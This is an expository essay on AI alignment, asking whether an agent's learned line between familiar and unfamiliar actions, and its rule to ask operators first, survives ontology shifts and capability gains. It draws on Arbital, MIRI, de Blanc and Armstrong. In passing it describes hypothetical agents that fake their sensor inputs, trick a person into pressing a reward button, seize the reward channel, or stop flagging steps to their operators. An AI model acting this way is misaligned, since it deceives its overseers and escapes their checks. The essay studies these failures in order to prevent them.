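# Whether an AI's boundary between familiar and unfamiliar actions survives changes in its world model and gains in capability

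## Background: conservative concepts and the rule of asking first

A conservative concept is a category that is simple enough to state as a rule, covers every positive example, and admits as little else as possible. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the AI safety non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed that an AI should learn its goals as conservative concepts. He set out the idea in *Conservative concept boundary*, a page on Arbital, a website for explanations of mathematics and AI alignment. Other researchers were debating it there by March 2016.

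Conservative concepts go with a rule about asking first. Arbital's *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI* concerns AI systems that carry out limited jobs for their users without pursuing long-range plans of their own. Its test case is an AI that someone can safely tell to paint all the cars on Earth pink. Among other requirements, the AI should check with the user before it develops new technology or takes control of new resources for the job. An agent that combines the two ideas takes familiar actions freely and asks before taking any others.

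Suppose such an agent runs a chemistry laboratory. Its operators, the people responsible for it, have shown it syntheses they accept, and it may carry out those and their close relatives unsupervised. It must ask before it uses a new process or acquires new resources, such as a reactor, a supplier account or a block of computing time. The agent's boundary is the line it has learned between familiar and unfamiliar actions. The agent defers when it asks the operators and leaves the decision to them. This arrangement may work well at first, but the agent's understanding of chemistry and its abilities can both change, and the boundary may then no longer separate the same things.

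### Narrow, but still a rule

In Yudkowsky's first illustration, someone has a category of numbers in mind and, when asked, says that 3, 5, 13 and 19 belong to it and that 4, 14 and 28 do not. Several rules fit all seven answers.

| Rule | What it admits | Kind of concept |
|---|---|---|
| All odd numbers | Infinitely many numbers, including −1 and 9^999 | Simple |
| Odd numbers from 3 to 19 | Nine numbers | Simple and conservative |
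| Primes from 3 to 19 | Seven numbers | Slightly more complicated, more conservative |
| Only 3, 5, 13 and 19 | The four examples | Conservative but not simple |

A learner that prefers the simplest rule will settle on the odd numbers and then accept 9^999, which has little in common with 3 and 19 except being odd. A rule that only lists the examples avoids that mistake but excludes every new number. A reader of the companion page reasonably objected that the list may not be the more complicated rule, since writing out so few examples may take less effort than defining "prime". The simplicity of a rule depends on the vocabulary available for writing it, so the conservative concept a learner ends up with also depends on that vocabulary.

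The same gap does harm when the categories concern the world. One early proposal for aligning AI was to train it on smiling faces as examples of what it should bring about. A powerful system that had learned only the simplest rule separating smiles from other things might turn all the matter within reach into microscopic smiley faces, because it could make far more of those than of whole human ones. A conservative concept would include only smiles on actual human heads. Yudkowsky's own example of a conservative way to produce smiles is to give people existing drugs such as heroin, and he claimed only that the outcome would be closer to the intended one, not that this would solve the problem.

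His more practical example is the burrito problem, in which an AI must make a real burrito that a person can safely eat. The designers show the system five burritos and five other objects. None of the other objects contains botulinum toxin, so the simplest rule that separates the two groups need not exclude it. The designers could add a burrito poisoned with botulinum as a negative example, but the system might still use ricin, and if they covered ricin, it might use radioactive iodine-131. They would have to think of every poison in advance. A conservative learner instead stays close to the positive examples, which happen not to be poisonous, in all respects, including those that nobody listed. The concept must still include a sixth burrito whose molecules differ from those of the first five.

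The MIRI research agenda *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) uses the example of a screwdriver to show that a conservative concept must be neither too broad nor too narrow. A system is given detailed 3D scans of 10,000 screwdrivers and 10,000 other objects, and its designers want it to make a fairly average screwdriver. The simplest description of a screwdriver probably includes extremely tiny ones, which may be cheaper to produce. The smallest possible concept includes only the 10,000 scanned screwdrivers, and since the system cannot copy any of them to the precision of the scan, it can make no screwdriver that fits the concept.

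The agenda explains the tiny screwdriver using an argument from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. When an objective depends on only *k* of the *n* variables that describe the world, a system optimising it will often push the remaining variables to extreme values, because the objective doesn't constrain them. If the objective leaves out size, the screwdriver may come out tiny. Conservatism is an attempt to keep the omitted variables near the values they had in the examples. In a talk for a general audience, published as MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*, Jessica Taylor said that the system may reject some good sandwiches but should not accept toxic or bizarre ones.

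How to build such a concept remained an open question. Taylor and colleagues considered generative adversarial training, in which one network makes objects and another tries to tell them from the real examples, but doubted that it would work for complex tasks. A system may distinguish objects far more finely than it can make them. If it lacked one shade of paint, for example, it could tell every screwdriver it made from the real ones. They also suggested defining the conservative concept as the set of instances the system considers unambiguously positive. They were not sure that "conservative concept" names a single real category rather than a loose family of intuitions about caution.

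### Drawing the boundary around causes

An AI observes burritos through cameras and other sensors. Two burritos can produce identical images even if only one is poisonous, so a tight boundary around the images would include both. Yudkowsky therefore wanted the system to draw the boundary around the modeled causes of its sensor readings.

Taylor and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with the example of a sandwich. During training, the system receives signals from a camera, a scale and a person who presses a button when there is food in the room. The training data fit two possible states of the world. In one, there is a sandwich on the table. In the other, the system has put a printed picture in front of the camera and a rock on the scale, and has tricked the person into pressing the button.

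They sketch a remedy that starts from a state *G* that certainly contains a sandwich. A function φ compresses each state of the world into a short list of features, and the system scores any state *S* by how close φ(*S*) is to φ(*G*). If the system selects features that predict future observations well, the state with the fake should be far from *G*, since moving the camera would reveal the paper. But a system could also plug its sensors into a virtual world it designed and receive exactly the observations a real sandwich would give. To address this, they suggest letting φ change only slowly over time. The features of the virtual world would then have to stay close to those of the moment just before the system entered it, when looking around the real room would still have revealed an empty table. They consider the approach worth exploring and leave its formal development to later work.

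A robot has already made a small version of the same error. A commenter on Arbital relayed an account from Chelsea Finn, a robotics researcher, whose team had trained a robot to recognise a block sitting in a slot and then to reproduce what it recognised. The robot held the block so that it looked to the cameras as if it were in the slot, though it was far away. Adding information about the position of the robot's joints apparently fixed the problem. The story is second-hand, and the commenter granted that it does not show the full difficulty, but it does show that the gap between sensor readings and their causes arises in practice.

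So for the laboratory agent, "accepted synthesis" has to refer to something in its world model, its internal account of what exists and what its actions will cause, rather than to a pattern of instrument readings. A world model's ontology is the set of basic things and properties used to express it. A chemist's might contain atoms, bonds and temperatures. An ontology shift is a change in that set. The standard example in Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* is an AI that learns from its programmers to treat carbon atoms as basic objects and later meets evidence that a carbon atom is a nucleus of six protons with electrons around it. A capability gain is an increase in what the agent can predict, plan or do. It can happen without an ontology shift. For example, the laboratory agent might learn to plan much longer syntheses while still thinking in atoms and bonds.

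### Familiar plans, and flags on unfamiliar ones

A narrow concept of the goal doesn't limit how an AI reaches it. An AI could produce an ordinary burrito by first building nanomachinery to assemble it. Conservative planning applies the same idea to the steps: the agent prefers steps that resemble those in plans its operators have approved, or that resemble the usual way of producing such a result. To make a burrito, it would buy ingredients at a shop and cook them. Yudkowsky also describes a computer game in which an AI has watched human players run about on the ground. If the AI is given the ability to fly and the job of moving a box across a room, a conservative plan keeps it on the ground.

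He intended conservative planning as a second safeguard in case another one failed, not as a way to cripple the system. If designers tried to limit the AI's overall impact, but it found a loophole that let it turn all reachable matter into pink cars, its plan would probably include a step such as taking stars apart for material. That step would not resemble any approved plan, so it would not go ahead automatically.

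The proposal has two versions. In the first, the agent searches for a plan with few or no unfamiliar steps. In the second, it may plan an unfamiliar step, but it flags that step to the user before acting. Flagging is useful when the unfamiliar route is better on other grounds, for instance when a nanomachine would cause fewer side effects than any available kitchen. The laboratory agent keeps to a known route with a poor yield under the first version, but under the second it can propose a new catalytic process and wait for an answer.

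Flagging gives the operators a real say, but it also makes safety depend on their judgement. Yudkowsky accepted that it would have the usual problems of having users check an AI's work. Taylor's talk gives the example of a system that writes stories for human approval and might turn to plagiarism, which is often easier to commit than to detect. The operators also see only the steps that the agent has recognised as unfamiliar, so even careful operators cannot refuse a step that the agent fails to flag.

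### Is it only a cautious classifier?

Readers of Yudkowsky's page soon asked whether this was anything new. Machine learning already had classifiers (systems that sort cases into categories) that put more weight on avoiding false positives, cases wrongly let in, than on avoiding false negatives, cases wrongly kept out. One commenter proposed a formula for the quantity that such a classifier would minimise:

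loss = 100(1 − λ) × (false positive rate) + (1 − λ) × (false negative rate) + λ × (regularisation)

The regularisation term penalises complicated rules, and λ sets how much this penalty counts relative to accuracy. The false positive rate counts a hundred times as heavily as the false negative rate.

Yudkowsky replied that every classifier tries in some sense to avoid false positives, so the description barely specifies a method. His concern was that the training data may be ambiguous in ways the designers do not know about. The AI then lacks the information to work out what they meant, however well it classifies the examples it has, so it is safer to stay very close to the positive examples.

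The number example supports him, at least if the classifier measures its errors only on the labelled cases. "All odd numbers" gets all seven of them right. Its false positive rate is zero, so multiplying that rate by a hundred adds no penalty, and the regularisation term then favours it as the simplest rule. A heavy penalty has an effect only where someone has supplied a negative example, and the burrito problem concerns the negative examples nobody thought to supply. Another commenter suggested that classifiers trained on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to fool them, might have more conservative boundaries. Taylor and colleagues answer that such training helps but doesn't solve the problem, because many models still have further adversarial examples afterwards. A third suggestion was that anything distinctive in the proposal must lie in detecting ambiguity, as with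 learners that can output "I don't know".

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, questioned whether designers should work on conservatism separately at all. In *To me, the most natural way*, Christiano (2016) suggested giving the AI a probability distribution over what "burrito" might mean and having it make the thing most likely to be a burrito, rather than the most burrito-like thing. Yudkowsky was not convinced that this would be conservative. If the negative examples were stale burritos and the positive ones fresh, the system might make burritos fresher than anything a cook would recognise. Or it might learn a model of how people judge burritos, then produce a strange object whose appearance makes them suddenly certain it is one. He allowed that a system able to fit many hypotheses at once might be conservative anyway, but thought that for systems not far above human level, it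 might be easier to build conservatism in directly.

Three days later, in the comment *It seems critical to distin...* (2016), Christiano separated two cases. In the first, designers might hope that the AI extends the concept "burrito" to new objects in the way they intend, and he felt hopeless about that. In the second, "burrito" might mean whatever a judging process that people can actually run would accept given enough time. An agent that can learn the concept "definitely a burrito" will then earn high reward by using it, so the designers need do nothing special about conservatism. Yudkowsky wondered where such a judge would come from, and what would protect it from poisons its builders had never heard of or from an AI that seized the reward channel. Christiano answered that the judge may need to be only modestly more powerful than the producer. If it checks about 1 per cent of cases,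 it can use fifty times the producer's resources on each and still add only half to the total resources used.

Christiano's argument is strong only where a trustworthy judge exists, and the laboratory agent has one for only some of its decisions. The operators judge the steps it flags. But the agent decides whether to flag a step by relying on its own extension of "familiar" to new cases, which is the situation Christiano thought hopeless. Random checks of unflagged steps would help with mistakes that operators can safely discover late, but would help less with a single catastrophic step unless the check came before the agent acted.

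Christiano thought it was an empirical question which parts of the problem would be hard for learning systems. Yudkowsky feared that nobody could answer it before mistakes became fatal. A toy system might seem to learn a concept perfectly because the test problems resembled the training problems, and its success would be little evidence about how a far more capable system would behave with a wider range of options.

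### Asking about nothing, or about everything

Yudkowsky hoped that a sufficiently conservative system might go on using options like those already approved, even after large new areas of planning had opened up. He also warned that if designers rely on conservatism for safety, it must have no loopholes, and that a powerful search may find a dangerous instance inside even a narrow concept. As a possible remedy, he suggested defining conservatism, relative to the AI's current world model and concepts, so that it excludes any option that is the only permitted one with some special feature the search is looking for. But he saw a problem with this definition, because every planned event is special in at least one respect, namely that the AI planned it. Taylor and colleagues consider any such safety method unsatisfactory in the long term if it depends on the system failing to discover some fact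 or think of some strategy.

Steven Byrnes (2020) later applied the idea to a different design. *Conservatism in neocortex-like AGIs* imagines an AI that builds its plans from smaller pieces, each with its own prediction of reward. The AI could rate a whole plan by the highest of those predictions, by their average or by the lowest. Taking the lowest is the most conservative choice, since a single bad piece then gives the whole plan a low rating. Alternatively, a monitor could detect conflict between the pieces and pause the AI so that people can decide. Byrnes acknowledged that either scheme needs a threshold, and that he did not know how to set one that would stop the AI in important cases without stopping it from doing anything at all.

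A learned boundary can fail in the same two directions. The laboratory agent might come to treat a new process as chemistry it already understands, and buy the reactor without asking. Or it might describe each synthesis in such detail that no run matches an earlier one, and ask the operators about every flask. The second failure is easier to notice, though it can lead to the first if tired operators start approving requests unread or loosen the threshold to get some work done. In the first, the agent asks nothing, so the operators cannot tell whether it has stopped recognising unfamiliar steps or has not met any.

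## What can change when an agent revises its world model

The laboratory agent's boundary refers to things in its world model, so revising the model can change what the boundary means. A rule about instrument readings would keep its meaning however much chemistry the agent learned, because its instruments would still send the same kinds of signal. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, noted that a goal defined over an agent's inputs avoids the problem in this way, but he rejected such goals because an agent could manipulate its inputs without improving anything in the environment.

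An agent faces what de Blanc calls an "ontological crisis" when it adopts a new ontology but its goal is still defined in terms of the old one. Suppose designers tell an agent to keep a room at a certain temperature and define temperature by the movement of atoms. If the agent then adopts a quantum model whose basic objects don't include atoms, it can no longer use the goal to decide which states to prefer. The boundary between familiar and unfamiliar actions can lose its meaning in the same way if it is defined in the old model's terms.

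### Four kinds of change

A world model can change in at least four ways, and some threaten a boundary more than others. Pärnpuu (2016), in *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, a philosophy thesis at the University of Tartu, argued that researchers were treating several related problems of very different difficulty as one.

A revised world model may keep the old objects but describe them in finer detail, as when atoms turn out to consist of nuclei and electrons. Pärnpuu considers this change easiest to handle where a bridge law links a term of the old theory to a term of the new one, as the molecular theory of heat links temperature to the motion of molecules. The agent can then rewrite its rule for which actions count as familiar term by term. This is harder when one old category corresponds to many new ones. "Heated to 80 °C" may cover heating by a hot plate, by microwaves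 or by a vigorous side reaction, and an agent with a finer model has to determine which of these the operators accepted.

Extra detail can also reveal mistakes. In the interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (Filan, 2022), Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, described a way to tell a refinement from a correction by translating between the old and new models and comparing the probabilities they give. In his example, one model describes a gas by its pressure, volume and temperature, and the other describes it as atoms bouncing around. With a single type of atom, the second model can reproduce the ideal gas law statistically, so the change is a pure refinement. With several types, the law may be slightly wrong, and the agent has corrected its old beliefs as well as refined them. Armstrong thought this formalism could express any ontology change, but he did not know whether it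 would be useful except as a tool for thinking. For the laboratory agent, a correction could mean that an accepted synthesis never worked the way the agent and its operators thought it did.

In a **replacement**, a basic kind drops out of the model, as the ether did when physicists stopped believing that light needed a medium. Most of the physics built on the ether survived in a new framework. Armstrong's examples show that some concepts survive such a change better than others. Energy has a clear successor in relativity. The everyday idea of temperature has two successors: a physical quantity that relates energy to entropy, and the feeling of hot or cold. The "air" and "fire" of ancient Greek physics have no real successor, although the prediction that a rock thrown into a pond will sink still holds. If a boundary uses a concept with two successors, someone has to choose between them, and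 if the concept has no successor, part of the boundary is undefined.

In an **expansion**, the agent adds new kinds of things to its world model and keeps the old ones. Suppose the laboratory agent knows only reagents and glassware, and then learns that engineered bacteria can make the same compounds. Its old beliefs may all have been true, but its rule now has to cover cases that nobody had in mind. Armstrong told Filan that human rights have been fairly easy to extend because the world contains a clear division between humans and everything else. The concept would have been more complicated if Neanderthals had survived in large numbers. Likewise, the boundary between familiar and unfamiliar actions can look sharp only because the agent has not yet met cases that are hard to classify.

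An agent may change its internal encoding, reorganising how it stores what it knows, perhaps to save computation, without discovering anything about the world. Yudkowsky, on Arbital, distinguishes not knowing what diamonds are made of from not knowing where an agent's model represents them. Designers who understood physics perfectly could still have the second problem, and he expected it to arise first, because an agent is likely to find a more efficient way to represent diamonds long before it discovers anything new about what they are made of. Ordinary learning constantly gives an agent reasons to compress and reorganise what it knows.

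Conventional software has a milder version of this problem. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ontology and Information Systems*, programmers' use of symbols in code can drift over time and make a system behave in unintended ways, which is one reason developers began to standardise their concepts. Programmers can at least look up a symbol and argue about its definition, but a learned model's concepts may be harder to read.

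The agent's reasons for choosing an encoding matter too. *What's a good ontology?* (2015) points out that whether a concept is good is an empirical question, but only relative to a goal. If the laboratory agent chooses concepts that help it predict yields, it may merge two procedures that differ only in who authorised the materials. Merging them doesn't make its predictions worse, but it removes a distinction the boundary depends on.

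Armstrong goes further and treats a capability gain as a change in the world model. In his toy example, an AI receives reward for images labelled "happy". All the happy images show smiling people and have the word "happy" written on them, so the AI need not distinguish the face from the text. Once the AI can change the text, the two features can occur separately, even though no new kind of object has appeared. The laboratory agent might similarly have used only chemicals from the stockroom, all signed for by a technician. Once it can place orders itself, "chemicals we have in stock" and "chemicals somebody signed for" no longer describe the same set, and its examples don't show which description the boundary should follow.

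### A diamond maximiser meets nuclear physics

Yudkowsky chose diamonds for his main thought experiment because they seem easy to define. The amount of diamond is the number of carbon atoms bound to four other carbon atoms. His imaginary agent has unlimited computing power and must make as much diamond as possible. This setup removes most difficulties other than how to connect the goal to the agent's world model.

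AIXI is a theoretical agent that considers every computable explanation of its sensory input and acts to maximise a reward signal. Each explanation is a program that predicts the next input. Some programs may contain a detailed simulation of the world, but there is no general rule for finding the part of an arbitrary program that represents diamonds. A boundary between familiar and unfamiliar actions would have the same problem, since "accepted synthesis" is no easier to find in the program than "diamond".

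The designers might therefore allow only explanations in a format they can read. Arbital calls the resulting agent AIXI-atomic. Its designers know atomic physics but not nuclear physics, and they let it consider only simulated universes of classical atoms. Carbon is a basic type of object in all these universes, so a short program can count the carbon atoms bound to four others. A boundary could work the same way, with a short program identifying which atoms a planned reaction rearranges and comparing the reaction with those the operators have accepted.

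Then the agent observes nuclear and quantum effects. An engineer would want it to redefine carbon in terms of nuclei and carry on, but AIXI-atomic can't consider a universe without basic atoms. Its simplest remaining explanation is that an enormous computer made of classical atoms is simulating quantum physics and feeding the results to the agent's camera. The agent then tries to increase the amount of diamond in the universe that contains the computer. Yudkowsky did not claim to know what it would do to achieve this.

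Letting the agent consider quantum universes would not help if its goal could still count only basic carbon. Every quantum universe would contain zero diamond by that count, whatever the agent did, so it would keep choosing actions for their effects in the improbable atomic universes. Yudkowsky points out that an agent behaves the same whether it assigns quantum universes no probability or assigns them all the same value.

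How a new world model affects a boundary depends on how the designers wrote the boundary. Suppose the rule is "act freely if the step matches an accepted reaction between atoms, and otherwise ask". In a model without basic atoms, no step matches, so the agent asks about everything. If the rule is instead "ask if the step involves a reaction between atoms that is not on the accepted list", the agent never asks, because no step involves basic atoms. The two rules have the same result for every reaction in the atomic model but opposite results after the shift. This is a reason to define what is familiar and treat everything else as unfamiliar, as a conservative concept does. Doing so doesn't protect an agent that, like AIXI-atomic, keeps its atomic model and applies the rule to the wrong universe.

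Pärnpuu reproduces a 2011 classification by Armstrong that rates the possible effects of an ontological crisis by danger. Armstrong rated a goal that picks up a lot of noise as the most dangerous, because people would find the change hard to detect. He rated a completely scrambled goal as less dangerous, even if the AI could act on it, because people might notice. Like added noise, a slight shift in a laboratory agent's boundary may give its operators no reason to check.

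The carbon-14 case is a small shift of this kind. Suppose the agent redefines carbon as a nucleus with six protons. Most carbon nuclei also have six neutrons, but carbon-14 nuclei have eight, so carbon-14 is heavier, though it forms the same bonds. The agent cannot discover by learning more physics whether a diamond made of carbon-14 should count, because the original goal did not distinguish it from other carbon. Arbital compares this with asking whether a chimpanzee is a person, in the sense of whether people should care about it a great deal. Someone could know every fact about chimpanzee brains and still not have the answer. Redefining a category in terms of its parts settles cases that the old definition did not address, and this may require a judgement about what matters.

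A mistake about isotopes could do more harm in the laboratory than in the diamond maximiser's case, because carbon-14 is radioactive. If the agent redefines its accepted syntheses by their chemistry, it may run one with carbon-14 and consider the run familiar. If it redefines them by the exact nuclei in its examples, the boundary may be too narrow. About 1 per cent of natural carbon is carbon-13, so a rule that allowed only carbon-12 would exclude every ordinary bottle of solvent. A sensible boundary would allow the natural mixture and flag an enriched one, but the old description of the syntheses doesn't distinguish between isotopes, so the agent needs some further reason to draw the line there.

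Arbital suggests separating the formal part of the problem from the choice of how to classify doubtful cases. One could first ask how an agent should redefine carbon if carbon-12 were the only isotope, and then how it should recognise a doubtful case and refer it to people. This division suits an agent that already has a rule about asking people, because it doesn't have to decide whether carbon-14 is carbon as long as it notices that its old rule for identifying carbon left the question open.

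### Mapping a new model onto an old one

De Blanc, then at the Singularity Institute (later renamed MIRI), tried to make the formal part precise. He offered his method as a starting point for others, not a solution. The method applies to models with a finite number of hidden states. At each time step, the agent takes an action. The world then moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend on the action and the previous state, and the agent receives an observation that depends on the new state.

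An agent replaces its old model *O*₀ with a new one, *O*₁. For each action *x*, a matrix *T*ˣ holds the probabilities of moving between states, and a matrix *A* holds the probabilities of each observation. De Blanc looks for a function φ that maps each state of the new model to a probability distribution over states of the old one. If the agent has a goal *U* over old states, it can evaluate a new state by translating it with φ and applying *U* to the result.

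He wants φ to depend only on the structure of the two models, not on how anyone labelled their states. φ should match the models exactly if they have the same structure, and approximately if their structures are nearly the same. He therefore searches for φ together with a function φ⁻¹ in the opposite direction, which need not be a true inverse. The agent should be able to translate a new state into the old model, predict the effect of an action there, translate the prediction back, and get roughly what the new model predicts directly. The same should hold when it starts from a state in the old model.

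The search minimises this total:

Σₓ D(*T*₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹*T*₀ˣφ) + D(*A*₁ ‖ *A*₀φ) + Σₓ D(*T*₀ˣ ‖ φ*T*₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(*A*₀ ‖ *A*₁φ⁻¹)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how badly one probability distribution approximates another, summed here over the columns of each matrix. The two sums over *x* penalise wrong predictions about the effects of actions, and the other two terms penalise wrong predictions about observations. (The formula printed in de Blanc has an extra map in each observation term, which would make the sizes of the matrices incompatible. His explanation asks for the terms in the form shown.)

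In his example an agent believes it is in a corridor with four positions. It can move left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then learns that the corridor has five positions. De Blanc ran a simple search ten times from random starting points, found several local optima and kept the best result:

| Position in the new corridor | Corresponding position in the old corridor |
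|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 with probability 0.503, 3 with probability 0.496 |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 |

The goal is preserved because only the right end of the new corridor corresponds to the right end of the old one, but a boundary might not be. Suppose the agent could enter old positions 1 and 2 freely but had to ask before entering 3 or 4. The new middle position then has a familiarity score of 0.503. If the designers set the threshold at one half, the agent may enter without asking because of a difference of 0.007. The corridor is symmetrical, so this difference presumably comes from the search. A conservative designer could require a score close to 1, but the method does not require this. It also does not specify which local optimum to use, and de Blanc called it ad hoc and impractical for large models.

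Two of its assumptions matter more for the laboratory agent. The method holds the agent's possible actions and observations fixed, and de Blanc left replacing sensors or motors to later work. But an agent that acquires a reactor gains new actions, which are among those the boundary is supposed to identify as unfamiliar. The method also requires the probabilities for each new state to add up to 1 across the old states, so it cannot record that a new state resembles none of them. It would have to translate a tank of engineered bacteria into some mixture of reagents and glassware. A poor fit would produce a high divergence, and a designer could make the agent ask whenever the divergence was high, although de Blanc does not propose this.

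A good fit can also mislead. If the agent's model includes no radiation detector and no effect of radiation on anything it tracks, carbon-14 will behave almost exactly like carbon-12 in both models. The method will match them closely, and the translation will omit the difference that concerns the operators.

### Three ways for a boundary to survive

The laboratory agent's boundary can "survive" a revision in three senses. It can classify old cases as it did before, track the same feature of the world in new cases, or still cause the agent to ask its operators when they would want to be asked. A revision can preserve any of these properties while removing another.

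| What happens in the laboratory | Same verdicts on old cases? | Same feature in new cases? | Asks when operators would want it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent learns about isotopes, keeps its rule about chemical reactions, and runs an accepted synthesis with carbon-14 | Yes | Yes | No |
| It regroups procedures by expected yield and admits an unknown type of reaction with a familiar yield | Yes | No | No |
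| It finds that an accepted synthesis releases a toxic vapour and begins to ask about it | No | Yes, if the feature was harmlessness | Yes |
| It can no longer recognise any accepted synthesis and asks about everything | No | No | Yes, and at many other times |

Agreement on old cases is the easiest to test, since the operators can rerun their examples after each update, but it is weak evidence of agreement on new ones. Filan raised a version of this problem with Armstrong using the Bitcoin blockchain, a public record that grows longer almost every day. Someone who wants a high bank balance might want it high always, or only until the blockchain reaches a certain length and low from then on. Both preferences fit everything the person has done so far. Armstrong answered that an AI should ignore such reversals unless there is some evidence for them, as scientists do with strange hypotheses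 that fit the data. This is a reasonable way to handle arbitrary reversals, but it helps less with carbon-14, where the agent has found a real difference that its examples happened not to contain.

Full agreement on old cases can also be undesirable. If an accepted synthesis turns out to release a toxic vapour, keeping it inside the boundary preserves a mistake.

Designers can check that the boundary still tracks the same feature only if they know which feature it tracked before. In the laboratory, that could be the type of reaction, the harmlessness of the products or the presence of a signature, because every accepted example had all three. A conservative concept was meant to spare designers from listing the relevant properties, but after an ontology shift they may have to name some of them to tell whether the agent has kept the right one.

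Operators want the agent to ask them at the right times, and it can fail to do so even if its world model stays the same. Pärnpuu discusses cases in which the level of detail is constant but the context changes, such as a pointing finger that is harmless in one culture and insulting in another. If a regulator restricts a common solvent, the agent may classify every synthesis as before, even though its operators now want to hear about some of them. What operators want to hear about also depends on what they know. Operators who have never heard of radioactivity won't ask to be told about carbon-14, though they would want to be told if they understood it. An agent that knows more than its operators would have to judge when a new fact would matter to them, and that judgement is much harder to specify than a list of accepted reactions.

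### Who counts as an operator?

An agent that is unsure how to reinterpret its rule can ask its operators only if it can still identify them, and "operator" is itself a concept in its world model that the revision may have changed. In an example from Arbital, an agent's goals describe its programmers as things made of carbon atoms, but the agent can find only quantum fields. It needs the programmers to tell it what "carbon" now means, but it can't find them until it knows.

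The problem can also take a more ordinary form in a purchasing system. Suppose the laboratory agent has learned that an operator is whoever answers requests at a certain terminal. Later its model distinguishes the person at the terminal from the software that drafts the person's replies, and both from the company that employs them. The agent may then have to decide whether an automatic approval counts as an answer. Asking at the terminal may not settle this, because the reply may come from the software.

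A commenter on Arbital thought the whole difficulty came from the artificial example, since nobody sensible would pick out the programmers by hand in a fixed ontology. An agent would learn what a programmer is from its perceptions, and could repeat the process under a new physical theory. More likely, the commenter thought, its beliefs about what "programmer" refers to would adjust along with its beliefs about physics. The commenter wrote six months later that this still seemed a serious objection, and that the philosopher Nick Bostrom had apparently reached it independently. The commenter did accept that getting agents to care about things in the world is a real problem.

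The objection is convincing for carbon atoms and quantum fields, since people went on recognising their friends after learning that their friends consist of particles. The objection is weaker for the purchasing system, because the agent must choose between several candidates that all fit what it learned. Learning the concept again from the same evidence would reproduce the ambiguity.

Yudkowsky sketched a related remedy in which designers who understood the format of the agent's model well enough would write a program to search it for objects matching a description, and run the program again after every update. For example, the program might identify the programmers as the agents that caused the AI's code to exist. The search could then find them even after a change of encoding made their old location in the model meaningless. But the people who wrote the laboratory agent's code may not be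 those who run the laboratory, so the designers would need to specify in the description whose permission counts.

Designers could instead define asking by a physical channel, such as a message through a particular camera or terminal. That gives the agent a fixed place to send its questions, but someone or something other than the operators might control the channel. To accept a new terminal when the old one breaks, the agent needs a more general concept of the operators, and the regress returns. Arbital treats this as a dependency that designers must record whichever option they choose.

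The practical solution may be for the agent to ask its operators about a proposed change to its model before adopting it, while "operator" still has its old meaning. Yudkowsky thought the problem might be manageable if programmers could read the updates fast enough, or if routine updates did not change certain parts of the representation. Neither condition is sure to hold for an agent that revises its model continually and learns chemistry its operators do not know.

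### Models with several levels

The diamond maximiser is unusual because it describes everything at the finest level. A realistic agent would use a multi-level map, thinking about wings when designing an aeroplane, atoms when doing chemistry and nuclei when doing nuclear engineering, while knowing that these all describe the same world. Arbital suggests that attaching goals to the higher levels might help. If "diamond" already exists as a category above "carbon atom", discovering nuclei changes the levels below it but may leave the category intact.

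This would help the laboratory agent because reactors, suppliers and operators are high-level objects, which discoveries in particle physics are unlikely to remove from its model. The old and new descriptions would also be connected, so the agent could say how the description underlying a familiar term had changed. The boundary might then remain readable after most updates.

When Yudkowsky wrote, nobody had proposed a formal theory of probability for such maps, even for an agent with unlimited computing power. He suggested starting with only two levels. The theory would have to let the agent fill in just part of the lower level, handle uncertainty at both levels, and learn new maps from evidence instead of using one built by hand. He thought even a purely theoretical account would be major progress. *What's a good ontology?* gives some reason to think the levels would stay connected, since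 it describes choosing an ontology as a process in which each version builds on the previous one. Those who later tried to translate between models started with much the same hope.

A high-level term can also stay the same when something important changes at a lower level. A boundary defined by "makes the usual painkiller" would allow any method of making it, including unfamiliar ones. Designers could require a step to look familiar at the lower levels too, but at the lowest level every step would look unfamiliar because no two flasks are exactly alike. The boundary therefore needs a rule for which differences at which level are large enough to count.

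## Why what counts as familiar depends on the agent's description of the world

To decide which differences are large enough to ask about, an agent has to measure difference, and the measurement depends on how it describes its actions. Yudkowsky suggested defining conservatism relative to the AI's current world model and concepts, and his number example on Arbital shows how much those concepts matter. "Primes from 3 to 19" is a short rule for an agent that has the concept of a prime. An agent that knows only odd and even needs the longer rule "odd numbers from 3 to 19, except 9 and 15", and it has little reason to add the exceptions after seeing the examples 3, 5, 13 and 19. So the first agent asks about 15 and the second accepts it, although both saw the same examples and looked for a simple, narrow rule.

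Having the agent check how closely a new action resembles the approved ones, instead of using rules, does not avoid this problem, because resemblance also depends on the agent's description of the world.

### Similar in what respect?

The philosopher Nelson Goodman argued in *Seven Strictures on Similarity* (1972) that whether two actions are instances of the same behaviour depends on how people interpret them. Someone who has just swatted a fly and hears "Do that again" may reasonably ask whether to swat another fly or make the same movement. Similarly, scientists need at least part of a theory before they can tell whether a second run of an experiment repeats the first. When the laboratory's operators approve a run, "the same again" could mean the same product, the same reaction, the same movements of a robot arm or materials from the same supplier.

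Goodman also describes three glasses, the first of water, the second of hydrochloric acid and the third of water with a drop of red dye. The first two look alike because both are colourless, but a thirsty person should group the first with the third. An agent that had learned from the first glass what people may drink, and judged by colour, would consider the acid more familiar than the dyed water.

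Stating the respect in which two things are similar removes the ambiguity, but Goodman points out that it also makes the word "similar" redundant. "These two liquids are similar in being acidic" just means that both are acidic. The instruction "ask about anything unlike what we approved" therefore becomes "ask about anything that lacks these properties", and someone has to specify the properties.

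Psychologists have found the same difficulty in human judgements of similarity. *Respects for Similarity* (Medin, Goldstone and Gentner, 1993) cites an earlier argument by Murphy and Medin that a feature's weight varies with the context and the task, so two objects have no single degree of similarity.

### Counting every property

An agent cannot judge similarity by counting every property instead of choosing some. The physicist Satosi Watanabe proved this in what he named the theorem of the ugly duckling. If similarity is measured by how many properties two things share, the theorem implies that an ugly duckling and a swan are as similar as two swans. Blumson restates the proof in *Does everything resemble everything else to the same degree?*, and a small laboratory case shows how it works.

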